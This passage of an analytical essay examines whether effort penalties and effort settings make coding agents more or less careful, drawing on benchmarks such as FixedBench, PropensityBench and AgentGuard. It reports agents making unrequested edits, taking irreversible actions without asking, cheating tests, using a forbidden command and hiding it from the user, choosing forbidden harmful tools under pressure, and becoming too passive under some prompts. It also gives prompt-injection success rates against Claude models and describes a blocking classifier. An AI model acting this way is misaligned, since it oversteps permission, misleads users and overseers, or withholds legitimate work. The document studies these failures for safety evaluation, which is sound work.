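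A cap works differently because it stops the agent from outside. Suppose an agent has to rename a function in 40 files and its budget runs out after 25. The other 15 still use the old name, so the program breaks. An agent that knew its budget could decline the job or finish a smaller part of it. In SafeLife, too, agents did the most damage in episodes they had half finished.

Many products offer an effort setting instead, often with five levels from low to max. According to the documentation of Kiro, a coding tool, lower levels give faster, shorter responses and use fewer credits. The setting's effects can differ between providers. Peter Mühlbacher, writing for the company FutureSearch, reports that the setting for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 also affects how many tool calls the model makes and how thoroughly it cross-checks results. The equivalent settings from OpenAI and Google mainly limit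 how much the model thinks. Users cannot see how a provider produces each level, and *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* recommends that providers specify how each level affects token budgets, run length and behaviour.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 got full marks on a business-software task at all five effort levels. At low effort, the task took 9 turns and 204 seconds and cost $1.00. At medium effort, it took 18 turns and 411 seconds and cost $1.85. The test did not count unrequested changes, so the extra nine turns could have been careful checks, unnecessary work or both.

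### Fewer actions or fewer checks

A user who turns down an agent's effort might expect fewer unrequested changes, because the agent does less of everything. But checking before acting also takes effort, so the agent might check less and take more shortcuts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains examples of both problems. Anthropic used other models to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training. Opus 5 often added fixes, tests and new files that nobody had requested. In one episode, the user asked only for an explanation of some code. The model found a bug, considered asking permission, but instead fixed it and added six tests. An effort penalty might well discourage such additions. However, the model sometimes submitted programs it had never run, or took irreversible actions without asking first, and a penalty could encourage both.

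Which effect is stronger depends on how much each action raises the agent's score per call. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for passing a set of tests and loses $c$ points per tool call. Rewriting a neighbouring file takes 12 calls and raises the chance of passing by 3 percentage points, a gain of 0.25 points per call. Rereading the surrounding code takes 2 calls and raises the chance by 1 percentage point, a gain of 0.5 points per call. If $c$ is between 0.25 and 0.5, the agent skips the rewrite but still rereads the code, as the user wants.

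Now suppose the agent is about to delete a folder and could find out with one call whether a colleague's program is using it. The tests don't cover that program, so the check adds nothing to the score and the agent skips it at any positive $c$. An effort penalty first removes the actions that add least to the score, including checks that protect only other people.

Limiting an agent's effort can favour harmful shortcuts, as with the vase on the shortest path. *ClashBench* (2026) tests whether a coding agent will disrupt a running program to complete a harmless request. Suppose the agent needs a network port that another program occupies. Stopping that program takes one tool call, while choosing another port and updating two configuration files takes three, so a penalty on calls favours stopping the program.

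Records of agents at work give some support to the worry that limiting effort reduces checking. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) sorted agents' reasoning and actions by purpose. At higher effort, agents could spend a smaller share of their reasoning on drawing conclusions from what they already had, and a larger share on retrieving and interpreting information, verifying results and recovering from mistakes. A lower setting would presumably cut some of that verification.

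Higher effort can also make a change smaller. Latitude, a software company, examined 65 runs in which agents had to fix a bug without seeing the tests. The agents that failed had diagnosed the bug correctly, but they rewrote a shared file and changed what one of its functions returned. The agents that succeeded at maximum effort reread the code, added a small guard in the right place and left the shared file alone. All the runs involved the same bug, so they don't show how often extra effort prevents such side effects.

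### Bugs that were already fixed

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. Its benchmark, FixedBench, gives an agent 200 real bug reports about code that already contains the fix. The agent should leave the code unchanged, although it may edit tests and documentation. Five recent models changed the code unnecessarily in 35 to 65% of cases.

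Gloaguen and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 mini at four thinking levels. It correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high. This weakly supports the view that agents take less care at lower effort, but each figure has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and the researchers report no significant effect.

The paper's significance test could not have detected a trend at the usual 0.05 threshold. It checks whether the rates rise in the same order as the effort levels. Four results can come in 24 orders, and two of these are perfectly increasing or decreasing, so even a perfect trend gives a p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. The size of the effect is more informative. The main experiment gives a rate of 60.5% for GPT-5.4 mini at extra high effort with the same prompt, so two runs of apparently the same setup differ by more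 than low and extra high effort do. The comparison of effort levels makes a large effect unlikely for this model, but a small one is still possible.

Gloaguen and colleagues also varied how hard it was for the agent to check whether the code needed changing. In the easy version, the agent could read the history of changes to the code and run its tests straight away. In the hard version, the history was removed, and the agent had to install the required software before it could run anything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone in 65.0% of cases in the easy version and 50.0% in the hard one. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate fell from 60.5% to 52.5%. Agents may check less when checking takes more work, which an effort penalty would also encourage. However, they also had less information in the hard version, which could explain some or all of the drop.

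### When more thinking doesn't help

Low effort may make agents careless, but the evidence is mixed on whether high effort makes them careful. People who tried Opus 5 before its release told Anthropic that it sometimes did worse at higher effort levels, where it could get stuck reconsidering its answer and rechecking what it had already verified.

Thinking also takes time. In *RT-Safe* (2026), models steer an agent through a simulated world that keeps moving while they think. Each combination of model and effort level faced the same 36 difficult routes. For the model called Sol, the collision count was 36.8 at low effort, 28.2 at medium and 31.5 at a higher level. Collisions may have risen again because better plans came too late, as a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 7 m during five extra seconds of thought. The difference of about three could also be due to chance.

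An agent can also think about a risk and then ignore it. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes agents that work out how to take the next step without considering whether they should take it. Some acknowledged a danger or proposed a safer alternative, but carried out the harmful action anyway. Asking them to reflect made the gap between their reasoning and their actions more obvious.

Studies of misuse and attacks give mixed evidence on whether reasoning makes agents safer. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), the ordinary version of one Qwen3 model refused 74.4% of harmful requests in a realistic setting, while the version with explicit reasoning refused 27.2%. *Risky-Bench* (2026) found that reasoning made agents more or less vulnerable depending on the model and where the attack came from. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 against malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads.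 In coding tasks, 7.03% of attacks succeeded with thinking and 17.44% without, but in web browsing, 31.5% succeeded with thinking and 17.8% without. Refusing an attacker differs from avoiding an accident, but these results make it unsafe to assume that more reasoning brings more caution.

### Deadlines and shortages in the prompt

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested 12 models under pressure in 979 scenarios. In each one, the agent has a task and two tools for it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and explain the damage it would do. The safe tool always fails, with a message that attributes the failure to the system behind the tool, which the agent can't fix. The agent must either use the harmful tool or leave the task unfinished.

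The agent first works without pressure. If it hasn't used the harmful tool, it receives 12 increasingly urgent messages and has up to 12 turns after each. In the time-pressure version, the deadline moves from more than six months away to less than an hour. In the resource version, the agent loses computing power and memory, and eventually has only one tool call left. Four other versions use financial losses, threats to the agent's survival, offers of power and weaker oversight. The table shows how often some of the models used the harmful tool. In the last column, the tool had a harmless-sounding name but the same warning.

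| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The increase under pressure partly reflects extra opportunities. An agent without pressure has one round in which to use the harmful tool, but an agent that goes through all the messages has 13. If o3 had an independent 2.2% chance of using it in each round, it would do so in about 25% of scenarios, more than the 10.5% that Sehwag and colleagues measured. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives about 39%, half the measured rate, so repetition is a much less likely explanation for that model. More than 90% of GPT-4o's harmful calls came immediately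 after a new message, which suggests that the messages matter too.

The pressure in this experiment comes from text in the prompt, not from training with a penalty on time or tool calls. Telling a model that it has one call left is different from rewarding it over thousands of episodes for making fewer calls. Sehwag and colleagues also found that all six kinds of pressure raised the rate of harm, so the result is not specific to time or resources.

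The design of the tools suggests that an effort penalty could encourage harm in these scenarios. The agent has to look up information before it can use the safe tool, but the harmful one needs no inputs. If the safe tool worked and needed three look-ups, it would take four calls, compared with one for the harmful tool. Any penalty per call would then favour the harmful tool, unless the reward also penalised using it.

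### Counting side effects in software

Side effects are easier to measure in software than in a physical setting such as a kitchen, because a tester can copy the files before the agent starts and compare them afterwards. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) describes SABER, a benchmark from about the same time, which detects violations from changes in the agent's workspace. VeriHarm-Bench gives each task two automatic tests, one for whether the agent completed the task and one for a particular harm, and counts the runs in which both happened. This count leaves out harm done in failed runs, so an agent that rarely completes its tasks will look safe. The benchmark also misses any harm it has no test for.

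A scoring guide written before the task can't list every unrequested action, such as adding an extra item to a shopping cart. The office-cleaning robot's designer faced the same limitation. To address it, the verifier in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes a separate pass over the record of what the agent did, looking only for side effects. Almost any unrequested side effect makes the run a failure, even if the agent also did what the user wanted.

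Comparing files can miss effects outside the computer. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) lists types of unintended behaviour by agents given harmless instructions, including deleted files, altered network settings, changes to accounts and unwanted messages. A tester can restore a deleted file from a copy but can't recall a sent email. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a blog post about two studies of four coding agents, gives similar examples, such as deleting a backup of login credentials or overwriting a shared branch of code. An agent can do either with one command, so a penalty on the number of calls would barely discourage it.

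None of the studies in this section trains the same model with and without an effort penalty and then counts its unrequested changes. They do suggest that lowering an effort setting can reduce checking as well as unnecessary work, but on FixedBench the setting made little difference to unnecessary edits. A training penalty could have a larger effect, because it changes what the model learns to do at every setting. The available results don't show whether that effect would be good or bad overall.

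### Instructions, training and permissions

Direct methods have larger measured effects. In the FixedBench experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues compared four prompts. The table shows how often each model correctly left the code alone.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then address it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
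| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

For GPT-5.4 mini, permission to leave the code alone raised the rate by 28 percentage points, while going from low to extra high effort raised it by 4.3. Telling the agents to reproduce the bug, which is extra checking, helped only if they also knew that doing nothing was acceptable. The best prompt did not reduce the models' success on bugs that did need fixing from scratch.

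The best prompt made the agents do worse when someone had only partly fixed a bug. They should then have changed the code, but Sonnet 4.6 left it alone in 81.3% of cases, up from 70.7%, and GPT-5.4 mini in 93.6%, up from 77.3%. Instructions can therefore make an agent too passive, as a large impact penalty does.

How much an instruction helps also depends on the model. According to All Things How, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. Telling them not to cheat lowered the rate to 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 12.5% for 4.7. Explicit rules can also fail. Anthropic reports that a near-final version of Opus 5 reasoned that a rule didn't apply, used the forbidden command to reach a website, and did not tell the user.

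Newer models do better on tests of destructive behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, gives failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.8 took far fewer reckless and destructive actions than its predecessor. These models differ in many ways, so the figures don't isolate the effect of training against destructive actions. Progress on one measure also doesn't guarantee progress on another, since Opus 5 behaved less recklessly than earlier models but ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8.

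Limits outside the model don't depend on its judgement. Anthropic's auto mode combines a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls with a check for malicious instructions in incoming material. In the web-browsing test, auto mode lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. The test covered attacks, not accidental side effects, and the figures don't separate the effect of the classifier from that of the check.

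*AgentGuard* (2026) gives more relevant evidence, from 300 runs of a coding agent with 15 guardrails learned from records of abnormal behaviour. Three reviewers compared these runs with runs of the same agent without the guardrails and found that the guardrails prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs. In 100 of these, the agent still completed all its legitimate work. The reviewers also found adverse effects in 32 runs. Most of these effects were legitimate work that the agent no longer did, but in 7 runs the guardrails introduced a new abnormal action. The average cost per run rose from $0.158 to $0.162, so a penalty on spending would be larger for the safer agent.
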